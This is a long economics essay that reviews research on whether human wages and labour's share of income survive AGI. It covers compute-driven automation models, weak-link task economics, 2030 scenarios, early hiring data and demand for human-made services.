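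A group of workers couldn't avoid this by setting up a zone with the partly automated technology. They would need compute to bake their bread, and compute can now also be used to make wine. Each person would therefore have to pay 0.09 meals for a loaf's worth of compute, leaving 0.91 meals.

Restrepo also acknowledges that a zone without AGI would have to compete for any other scarce resource, which weakens the argument. Benzell imagines people going to the forest to start again and finding that the AI has already taken the wood. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would rise even if it didn't. But if rents rose and wages fell, a worker who owned no land would be poorer.

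Benzell also worries that investors will stop funding the tools and training that make people productive, because investing in machines pays better. He still puts the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI at about 70%, and reading the paper barely changed his view. Whether wages will be higher remains an open question because today's wages include premiums for work that machines can't yet do, and Restrepo's theorem doesn't guarantee that those premiums will last.

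### Minerals, changing tastes and the supply of compute

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. Doubling the number of people and the amount of compute may not double output if the supply of rare earth minerals stays the same. Restrepo's results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

Restrepo's formula covers both how the economy makes things and how much consumers value them, and constant returns might hold for the first but not the second. A family with twice the income doesn't buy twice as much of everything, and some goods, such as the best house in town, are valuable because other people can't have them. These points weaken the case for the exact formula more than the case for the basic mechanism, since machines could do most of the extra work too.

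Their most important objection may be that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and from 2014 to 2023 they did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. But algorithms also have limits. If both kinds of progress slowed, doubling the world's compute would cost about twice as much, and it might stop being worthwhile long before machines had taken over all bottleneck work. Labour's share would then stop falling before it reached zero.

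Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth like this supports Restrepo's premise for now, but it can't continue for decades unless each dollar keeps buying much more compute, because spending on chips would otherwise soon exceed GDP.

This compute also requires investment, and Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that some of the money for automation comes from workers' savings. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can reduce the savings that fund further automation. They use "breakaway" for the point at which machine owners save enough from their own income to keep automation going. Until then, the economy could still need workers' savings even if it needed less of their work.

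For the labour share to vanish, machines must also be able to do all bottleneck work at a practical cost. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, finds that labour keeps a positive share if some essential physical work stays too expensive to automate, a possibility discussed in the next section.

### If human tasks have no upper limit

Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) compare this possibility with one in which machines can never do some tasks. They break jobs into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they mostly take to mean the compute a machine needs. Over time, machines can do more complex tasks. Whether they can eventually do all of them depends on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of what people do.

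This model produces the rise and collapse of wages mentioned earlier. When too few tasks still need people to employ every worker, some have to go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine would earn. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks. In one example, wages fall by about 85% after the automated share of tasks passes roughly 83%.

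Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks people do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
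| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some very hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year even though wages have collapsed. Wages recover in the burst scenario because the economy builds enough machines to make workers scarce again in the tasks that only people can do.

These simulations also help to answer the question about average wages. Korinek and Suh set the starting point to match a labour share of 66%. By their formula, the wage is 0.5 in an economy without automation, about 1.40 at the start of the simulations, and 0.5 again after full automation. Workers are then no worse off than they were without automation, as Restrepo's theorem requires, but their wage falls by almost two-thirds from its starting level.

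One argument for an upper limit on the complexity of human tasks is that the brain can do only a finite amount of calculation. New occupations don't refute this, because a new job can consist of old tasks. Korinek and Suh give the example of writing prompts for AI, which involves deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An upper limit seems more likely than not, so wages would probably keep rising forever only if automation advanced slowly, or if laws and customs reserved jobs for humans.

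Even endlessly complex tasks wouldn't guarantee good wages, because the speed of automation matters too. With the numbers in the simulations, wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18% if they take over 9%. Beyond that point, faster automation slows wage growth, and if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, wages eventually collapse because the supply of machines can't grow fast enough to keep workers scarce. In another version of the abstract, Korinek and Suh say that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. They take the speed of automation as given, but the incentive to automate that Nottingham describes could speed it up as wages rise.

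Wages do worse if production also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as scarce minerals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of production, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, workers earn no more than the return on the machines that could replace them, although some tasks can still be done only by people. The fixed resource holds back the building of new machines, so even very slow automation eventually outpaces it.

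## What changes when only cognitive work is automated

Cognitive work, such as drafting a contract or diagnosing an illness, produces information or decisions. AI might take over nearly all of it years before robots could fit a boiler or bathe a patient. People would still do most physical work, and employers might pay much more for it than they do today, because extra cognitive output is a poor substitute for physical work.

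### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe tasks as "weak links" when production needs all of them, so that a limited supply of one task keeps total output finite even with an infinite amount of every other. Tasks are weak links when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. This elasticity measures how easily producers can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another.

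Suppose an industry has 100 designers and 100 builders, each of whom does one unit of work a day. If design and building matter equally and σ is 0.5, then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ design + 0.5 ÷ building)

The last two columns of the table show how much one more unit of each kind of work adds to output, which is also what it earns in a competitive market.

| Situation | Design | Building | Output | Pay per unit of design | Pay per unit of building |
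|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI doubles design | 200 | 100 | 133 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| AI raises design tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| Unlimited design | No limit | 100 | 200 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Designers become builders | 1,000 | 200 | 333 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
| Robots build too | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When AI raises the supply of design tenfold, output less than doubles. Designers' pay falls by 97%, while builders' pay more than triples. If the designers then retrain as builders, the existing builders lose some of their gain, but all 200 people earn nearly three times what they earned before AI. Once robots can build as well, pay returns to its starting level of 0.50, although output is ten times higher than before AI.

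In the third row, builders receive 91% of all income and could halt production by staying at home. By almost any measure they matter more than ever, but only because robots can't yet build. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links also create risks, because damage to a single one can be very costly.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because most estimates of how easily firms can substitute machines for workers are below 1. They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income going to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Computing became so cheap that its owners received a smaller share, like the suppliers of design in the table.

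The owners of AI won't necessarily lose out too. Improving machines at tasks they already do lowers their owners' share of income when σ is below 1, but automating new tasks raises it. Labour's share depends on which happens faster.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic", so the exact percentage is uncertain.

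Their simulations depend heavily on how quickly the last weak links are automated. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, the equations produce infinite income around 2060. Real income can't be infinite, so this result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up enormously until something outside the model limited it. Even in this scenario, income becomes infinite only after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

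Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this idea. The two groups disagree partly about whether the economy can work around a scarce task. For example, factories can make most of a house in sections, which leaves less for builders to do on site. The more often such workarounds are possible, the less the remaining human tasks will hold back growth, and the less they will pay.

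### How long physical work might last

Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Humans evolved sight, balance and dexterity over millions of years, but nobody evolved to play chess. Bara uses the paradox to modify Restrepo's model, in which compute eventually replaces people in all essential work, and gives a numerical example with dates. The number of years until machines could do all of one kind of work is:

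years = ln(compute per hour of work × hours of work ÷ compute available now) ÷ growth rate of compute

In the example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. People work 10^9 hours a year. The world can initially perform 10^22 operations a year, and this capacity grows by about 22% annually. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income is one half between those two dates and zero after the second.

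The one half is an assumption. Bara gives cognitive and physical work equal weight in a formula with σ equal to 1, so each always earns half of all income. If the two are weak links, as Jones and Tonetti think, labour's share would rise during those 80 years, as the builders' share did. The example also leaves out buildings, vehicles and other ordinary capital, whose owners would take part of the income from physical work.

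The dates are even less secure. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI capacity as about 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses the same number for a whole year, which makes the yearly total about 31.5 million times too low. The example also uses 10^9 hours of human work, which is only what half a million full-time employees do in a year. The table recalculates the dates with 3.5 billion workers, the corrected yearly total, and compute tripling every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

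| Change to Bara's example | All cognitive work | All physical work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Compute triples every year | 2 years | 17 years |
| 3.5 billion workers | 56 years | 136 years |
| Yearly compute corrected | Already possible | 6 years |
| More workers and corrected compute | Already possible | 50 years |
| All three changes | Already possible | 9 years |

AI can't yet do all cognitive work, so something else in the example must be wrong. The example may underestimate how much computation cognitive work takes. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. At that rate, 10^14 operations produce about 500 tokens, far fewer than an AI agent would use in an hour of serious work. The example also assumes that suitable software exists and only compute is missing, but in 2026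 the models still fail at many office tasks.

Robots have progressed faster than a 92-year wait would suggest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

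The comparison is indirect because these are success rates, while Bara's dates depend on compute. Bara's figure for physical work implies that replacing one person takes about 280 H100 chips running continuously. A model that people also use for writing and programming can already steer a simulated body, so it is hard to believe that physical work in general needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work.

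Neither result shows that robots are ready to replace most manual workers. A robot that handles 500 parts in a shift with 96% success makes 20 mistakes, and somebody has to notice and fix them. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen or building site difficult. Robots need motors, batteries and factories as well as compute, and Bara's formula doesn't include the time it takes to build them. The 2026 results are a good reason to distrust the 92-year figure, but they don't support any particular shorter one.

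### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed forecasting framework for a period of mainly cognitive automation. It covers the United States up to 2030 and divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the framework, AI can do some of these workers' tasks but none of the tasks of the other group, which includes electricians and cleaners.

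The share of work that involves AI is the share it could do multiplied by how often people use it for that work. If AI could do 30% of all work and people used it 40% of the time, it would be involved in 12%. In some of that work, AI helps people get more done. In the rest, it replaces them, and the money that paid their wages goes to whoever owns the machines.

This transfer can be large even when the gain to the economy is small. If a machine does $100 worth of office work for $95, workers lose $100 of pay, the machine's owners receive $95, and the saving is only $5. Economists call this "so-so" automation.

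In the second step, cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for non-cognitive work, which is in greater demand because it is now a weak link. The search takes time because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so unemployment rises. Pay in cognitive jobs also falls, but gradually.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios. The table's figures are for the start of 2030, except growth, which covers the preceding year.

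| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Portion of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
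| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly as much as they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers' total income at the level it would have reached without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy could afford this, but Korinek and colleagues note that no government has ever compensated workers on that scale for losses from new technology.

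The effect on wages depends heavily on how quickly investors can add machines, buildings and compute. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than without AI. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly as assumed, the wage is 9.2% lower, and if investors supply as much as anyone wants at the usual return, it is 30% higher. When capital is scarce, its owners earn higher returns, which leaves less for workers.

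The outcome also depends on how quickly cognitive pay can fall. If it adjusts immediately, it drops by 42% compared with a world without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%, so someone watching only the unemployment rate would miss the fall in pay. If it adjusts very slowly, pay ends up 2.8% higher for those who still have jobs, but unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24%.

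The gain in output also depends on σ. Pay in cognitive jobs makes up about 37% of GDP. With the σ of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would raise output by about 60% if nothing else changed. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it would raise output by about 22%. Jones co-wrote both papers, so the estimates vary widely even within one economist's work.

The model doesn't show whether people will become irrelevant in the long run. Its long-run wage typically rises because it assumes that people keep all the physical work while the supply of capital catches up. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also assumes that displaced workers earn the full wage of their new occupation from the first day, as if a former office manager could immediately earn as much as an experienced electrician. It omits any fall in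 spending by people who lose their jobs, so it can't be used to judge whether the economy needs human customers.

The Anthropic Institute published the paper, which bases some of its starting values on data about the use of Anthropic's Claude. An interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers choose their own assumptions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people's beliefs about how powerful AI is, though it isn't obvious which scenario would suit it best, since 15% growth might attract investors and 18% unemployment might attract regulators.

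### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents were asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation.

Fifty-two percent of respondents expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40% thought it would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times.

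When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and 4.6% unemployment among cognitive workers. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, less than a third of the sample, and those with firm opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer them all. The survey is useful for seeing what the public's beliefs would imply, but it isn't independent evidence that the substantial scenario is the most likely.

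### A falling share with rising wages

Wages can rise while labour's share falls if output per worker grows fast enough. In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by a quarter, but output per worker grows by about 45%, partly because fewer people are working. As a result, the average wage of those in work rises.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a lower labour share would raise wages in today's rich economies. They show that wages in a competitive economy peak at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises wages until the labour share falls to that level, because output grows by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. Further automation then cuts wages, which reach zero when the labour share does.

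They estimate that labour's share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

These estimates have a serious weakness, because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. Leaving out a small correction term, the formula for the percentage change in wages when the labour share rises by 1% is:

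change in wages = 1 − labour share × ln(capital per hour worked)

With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour worked, the calculated effect of the labour share on wages is about −2.3, so a falling share raises wages. If the same capital is measured as 0.25 thousand dollars, the effect is about +1.8, so a falling share lowers them. A real economic effect can't change direction with the unit of measurement. Unless a further argument shows that the dollar is the right unit, the claim that all twelve countries would gain from a lower share is unproven.

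Autor and Kausik also warn that their result assumes new technology causes the fall in labor's share of income. If the share falls because companies have more market power, workers lose.

### When AI agents can work together

A company could have AI agents that are better than its staff at every cognitive task and still need people to make the agents' work fit together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that this partly explains why AI has changed the economy so little. They distinguish competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as programming, from coordination, which is how well agents cooperate. They think AI must cross a threshold in each to transform the economy.

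Coordination can be a weak link like any other. Suppose a software project takes eight hours of programming and two hours of meetings in which people agree on what to build and settle conflicts between teams. If AI cut the programming time to zero, the project would still take two hours, so automating programming alone could make it at most five times as fast. An AI that could also handle the coordination would remove this limit.

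The size of companies might also change. In the economist Ronald Coase's theory, a firm grows until organising one more activity internally costs more than buying it from another firm. Imas suggests that sufficiently cooperative agents could remove this limit. Such a company might contain millions of agents and very few people, and the managers whose pay had risen while coordination was scarce would lose their advantage.

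Imas notes that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, so a model could cross this threshold without an obvious jump in its published scores. He also expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. In Korinek and colleagues' model, that happens only if pay adjusts quickly. Otherwise, most of the damage appears as unemployment, so researchers need data on both wages and employment.

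### What hiring data show so far

Studies of AI's effect on jobs often focus on young people, because a company that needs fewer workers can usually stop hiring long before it lays anyone off. If a firm with 100 staff loses ten a year and replaces only five, its hiring halves but its headcount falls by just 5%.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) compares young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI with their peers. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19% lower. Because this is a gap between two groups, it doesn't show how many young people are out of work. Some who would once have taken an exposed job may have found other work, as young women did when telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators.

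*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. The example of the firm with 100 staff shows how both can be true. The results could mean that larger losses are coming, or that employers are delaying permanent contracts until they know what AI can do.

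Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI can't easily explain the decline in those jobs, but a weak economy can explain it both there and in more exposed jobs.

The French comparison should remove the effect of a slowdown that hits every occupation equally, but not of one that hits exposed occupations hardest. Interest rates were rising in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A cautious reading of the three studies is that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter exposed occupations, by an uncertain amount, and has not yet caused widespread job losses.

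A larger change would be slow to show up in economy-wide figures. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI was involved in only about 1.4% of the work Americans do. Their three scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so small effects at that stage are consistent with all of them. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing.

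Hiring data can't show whether people will remain economically relevant, even if the effects on office workers become much larger. If accountants can't find work because of AI, that is evidence that machines can do accounting. Their chances of finding other well-paid work depend on how long robots take to learn the physical jobs where AI has made workers scarce.

Pay in those jobs is therefore worth tracking alongside the cost of robots. If cognitive automation is creating weak links, electricians' wages should rise faster than accountants'.

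## Whether demand for human-made services can keep labour's share high

Electricians' wages would stop rising once robots could wire a house as well as people can, but singers' wages might keep rising because many concertgoers want to hear a person. A concert is a human-intrinsic good, meaning a good or service that people value partly because a person provides it. If machines produced much more of everything else while the number of people stayed the same, such goods would become relatively scarce, and people might spend most of their income on them. Restrepo excludes this outcome from his model by assuming that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human provider.

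### How a mild preference could be enough

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell illustrates the argument with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods each person has, L is the amount of human-made goods, and e is about 2.718. Each bracket starts at 0 and approaches 1 as its quantity grows. Machine-made goods can therefore provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so people could live very well without any human services.

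Buyers adjust their spending until prices are in proportion to what one more unit of each good adds to their satisfaction. If L stays at 1, because there are only so many people to do the work, then:

labour share = e^−1 ÷ (e^−1 + 10K × e^−K)

| K | Value of one more machine-made unit | Value of one more human-made unit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
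| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

When K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine-made unit falls to less than a hundredth of what it was. People have twice as many of these goods but spend far less on them. Human-made goods add no more satisfaction than before, but they are now worth about 800 times as much as the same quantity of machine-made goods. For example, someone who already has a huge supply of clothes and appliances would rather have one concert ticket than twice as many of those goods.

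Labour's share could be 99% without people badly needing each other's work. At K = 10, losing every human-made good would reduce their satisfaction by only about 6%.

Human-made goods are also a luxury in this example. If the average person has 5 machine-made units and 1 human-made unit, anyone with less than 38% of the average budget buys only machine-made goods. Someone on the average budget spends about half of it on human-made goods, and someone with ten times as much spends about 81%.

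Trammell says standard growth models underrate the possibility that demand for human-made services keeps labour's share high, for two reasons. Most of them treat everything the economy makes as one product, which people can either consume or turn into machines at a fixed rate. Labour then keeps a high share only if people remain essential for building machines as well as for giving concerts. But few buyers care whether a person built the robot that built their car, so robots could be made without human help while concerts still required singers. The models also usually assume that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions, so no service can take a larger share of spending as people get richer.

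### What people will pay for a human

Imas makes a broader version of the argument. His "relational sector" includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers as well as performers, and he says nearly 50 million people in the United States already do these kinds of work. He claims only that labour's share will remain substantial, not that it will rise or stay at its current level.

One of Imas's examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The company also credited ceramic cups and better seats for keeping customers in its cafés, so the example doesn't show how much the baristas alone contributed. Imas also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.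 But restaurant customers pay for the food and the location as well as the waiter's work.

His experiments give more direct evidence. Imas and Kristof Madarasz (2023) found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a good when they learned that a randomly chosen group would be barred from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off to anyone.

In newer work by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas instead told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. In both accounts, AI involvement made a print seem less exclusive.

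These percentages measure the value of owning something rare. They don't show how much more a patient would pay for a human nurse, or whether the patient would still pay it if machine nursing were excellent and nearly free. The most a human provider could charge is:

highest price = price of the machine's version + extra value of having a person − extra value of the machine's better quality

Suppose a robot gives a good haircut for $2, and a customer would pay $10 more to have a human barber. The barber can charge up to $12. If the robot's haircut is better, and the customer values the difference at $6, the barber can charge only up to $6. Richer customers might pay far more than $10 extra for a human barber, as Imas expects, but an experiment at today's incomes can't show that.

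People's stated preferences are a poor guide to what they will pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people would do so, using real incentives. They showed 654 people a short story labelled as either human or AI writing, and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI writing, but would pay and work just as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

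The market experiment in *Creative destruction* produced a similar result with 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 computer games. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, and a second AI designed others without human input. In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 37 cents to play a human-designed game instead of a basic version for at least a minute, and 47 cents to play an AI-designed one. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also fetched less than the AI-designed games.

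Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference to the advantage of the AI's games, which across the studies was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. But this is a weak test of demand for human work, because an AI wrote the code for every game and buyers never met the designers. The researchers also caution that the result may not extend to markets with star performers, such as music.

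Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the illustration website Pixiv in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*. After AI image generation launched, human illustrators' posts received fewer bookmarks. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most.

The evidence for a human premium is strongest for unique works of art and weak for cheap digital products. None of these experiments tested nursing, teaching or childcare, where the personal relationship may matter much more and where many of Imas's 50 million people work.

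Even a large premium today might not last. Imas grants that people might come to see an AI therapist as better than a human one. He suggests evolution could preserve the preference for people, because those who want human company are more likely to find partners and have children. This is speculative, and evolution would probably be far too slow to protect jobs this century.

### Where else the money could go

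Trammell doesn't believe his example describes the long run. He expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall in labour's share but probably not to stop it, because there are many ways people can keep spending on machines and natural resources.

Many things besides human work will stay scarce. Nobody can manufacture another natural beach or Roman coin, and only a limited number of private jets can use the same flight path. Patents can keep new products scarce too. The owners of such things could receive the money that goes to singers in the example.

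Contests can also absorb spending without limit. If two companies are suing each other and one doubles its number of AI lawyers, the other may have to do the same. When the value of a good depends only on your share of the total supply, doubling the supply halves its price, so total spending on it stays the same. Labour's share then can't approach 100%, but it needn't fall to zero. If the bigger spender almost always wins a war, one more unit of military equipment might stay just as valuable however much each side already had. Military spending could then grow until labour's share was negligible.

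Some people may always want more of what machines can provide. A philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would always want another data centre, and people may keep paying for longer lives. In Patel's interview, Trammell adds that such people have more reason to save, so they would gradually accumulate most of the wealth. Spending across the economy would then reflect their tastes, even if most people preferred human-made services such as concerts.

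Competition for status might or might not sustain demand for human work. Imas expects that it will, because people always want to outdo each other. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes a premium for human work from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price makes people want a good more. It finds that nobody has yet systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods in markets full of AI products.

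Rich people can also seek status by owning things. They already buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers, sometimes accepting a lower return for the prestige. In the Forethought essay, Trammell argues that wealth will gradually concentrate among those who compete by investing, because those who compete by hiring entourages spend their money. Even two people competing to own the most machines could drive labour's share towards zero.

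### The cost of spending time with people

Even a free human service can be too expensive if it takes time away from something better. Trammell points out that people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis wouldn't switch to a human driver just because the ride was free. He changes the satisfaction formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human services:

satisfaction = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

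N is the quality of machine-made experiences. When K is large, a full day of these experiences is worth N and a full day with human providers is worth 1. People then spend all their time on human services if N is 0.8, but if N rises to 1.2, they spend none, whatever the price.

Real people like variety, so the switch wouldn't be this sudden. The argument is also much stronger for entertainment than for care. A patient spends an hour being bathed and dressed whether a nurse or a robot does it, so choosing the nurse takes no extra time. Tailors and cooks take up little of their customers' time, though Trammell notes that each human-cooked meal still uses up appetite that could have gone to a better one.

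### New machine-made goods

Trammell's most important counterargument is that machines will produce new kinds of things as well as more of the existing ones. In 1940, the original Coca-Cola had more than half of the American soft drink market. Its share is now below 20%, even though the company could limit supply to the most profitable amount. If the only other drink had been 7Up, people would have grown tired of 7Up and Coke would have become more valuable, but competitors kept inventing new drinks.

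He also imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers by comparison, mainly because they have cars, phones and other things that no number of horses could replace.

The original example can include new goods if V represents the range of machine-made goods. The first part of the formula becomes 10V(1 − e^−K/V), so a wider range raises the maximum satisfaction that machines can provide. The table shows labour's share when L is 1 and V grows at different rates.

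| K | Range never grows | Range grows with the square root of K | Range grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the quantity of goods grows a hundredfold but their range grows only tenfold. Labour's share falls at first, then rises to 89% because people eventually tire of the goods. Labour's share would keep falling only if the range kept pace with the quantity. Trammell expects the range to keep pace for an extremely long time, because AI could invent new goods.

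The Mongolian example is less reassuring for workers than it looks. For a thousand years, people kept earning a large share of income without becoming singers because making goods, including cars and phones, required their labour. According to Trammell, capital still receives only about half the value of American computers and electronics across the whole supply chain. If machines ran the entire chain, people could earn wages only from goods and services that buyers specifically want humans to provide.

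Imas replies that today's rich can already choose from an enormous range of machine-made goods, and they still buy handmade clothes and art and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in a comment under the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, yet society as a whole still spends almost nothing on performers. Today's rich may be buying handmade things only because nobody has yet invented what they would prefer.

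This is a good objection to using billionaires as a forecast. But Trammell's history is mostly about performers, while Imas's argument is mostly about care, education and hospitality. The historical shift into services, much of which Comin and colleagues attribute to rising incomes, fits Imas's account better. That evidence isn't decisive, because patients have always needed nurses to do the work, and nobody knows how much of the bill was for human company.

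### What has happened in the United States

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured both forces in American data. He calculated how much of each good's price ends up as wages across its whole supply chain, and matched this to what households buy. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. If people keep the same tastes as they get richer, economic growth should therefore raise labour's share.

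The other force is cheaper equipment. In a 2018 version of the paper, Hubmer shows that the price of equipment and software fell relative to consumer goods by about 3% a year before 1982 and about 6% a year afterwards. Labour's share fell most for the goods that relied most on equipment. In his model, the two forces roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s, after which the effect of cheaper equipment was larger and labour's share declined.

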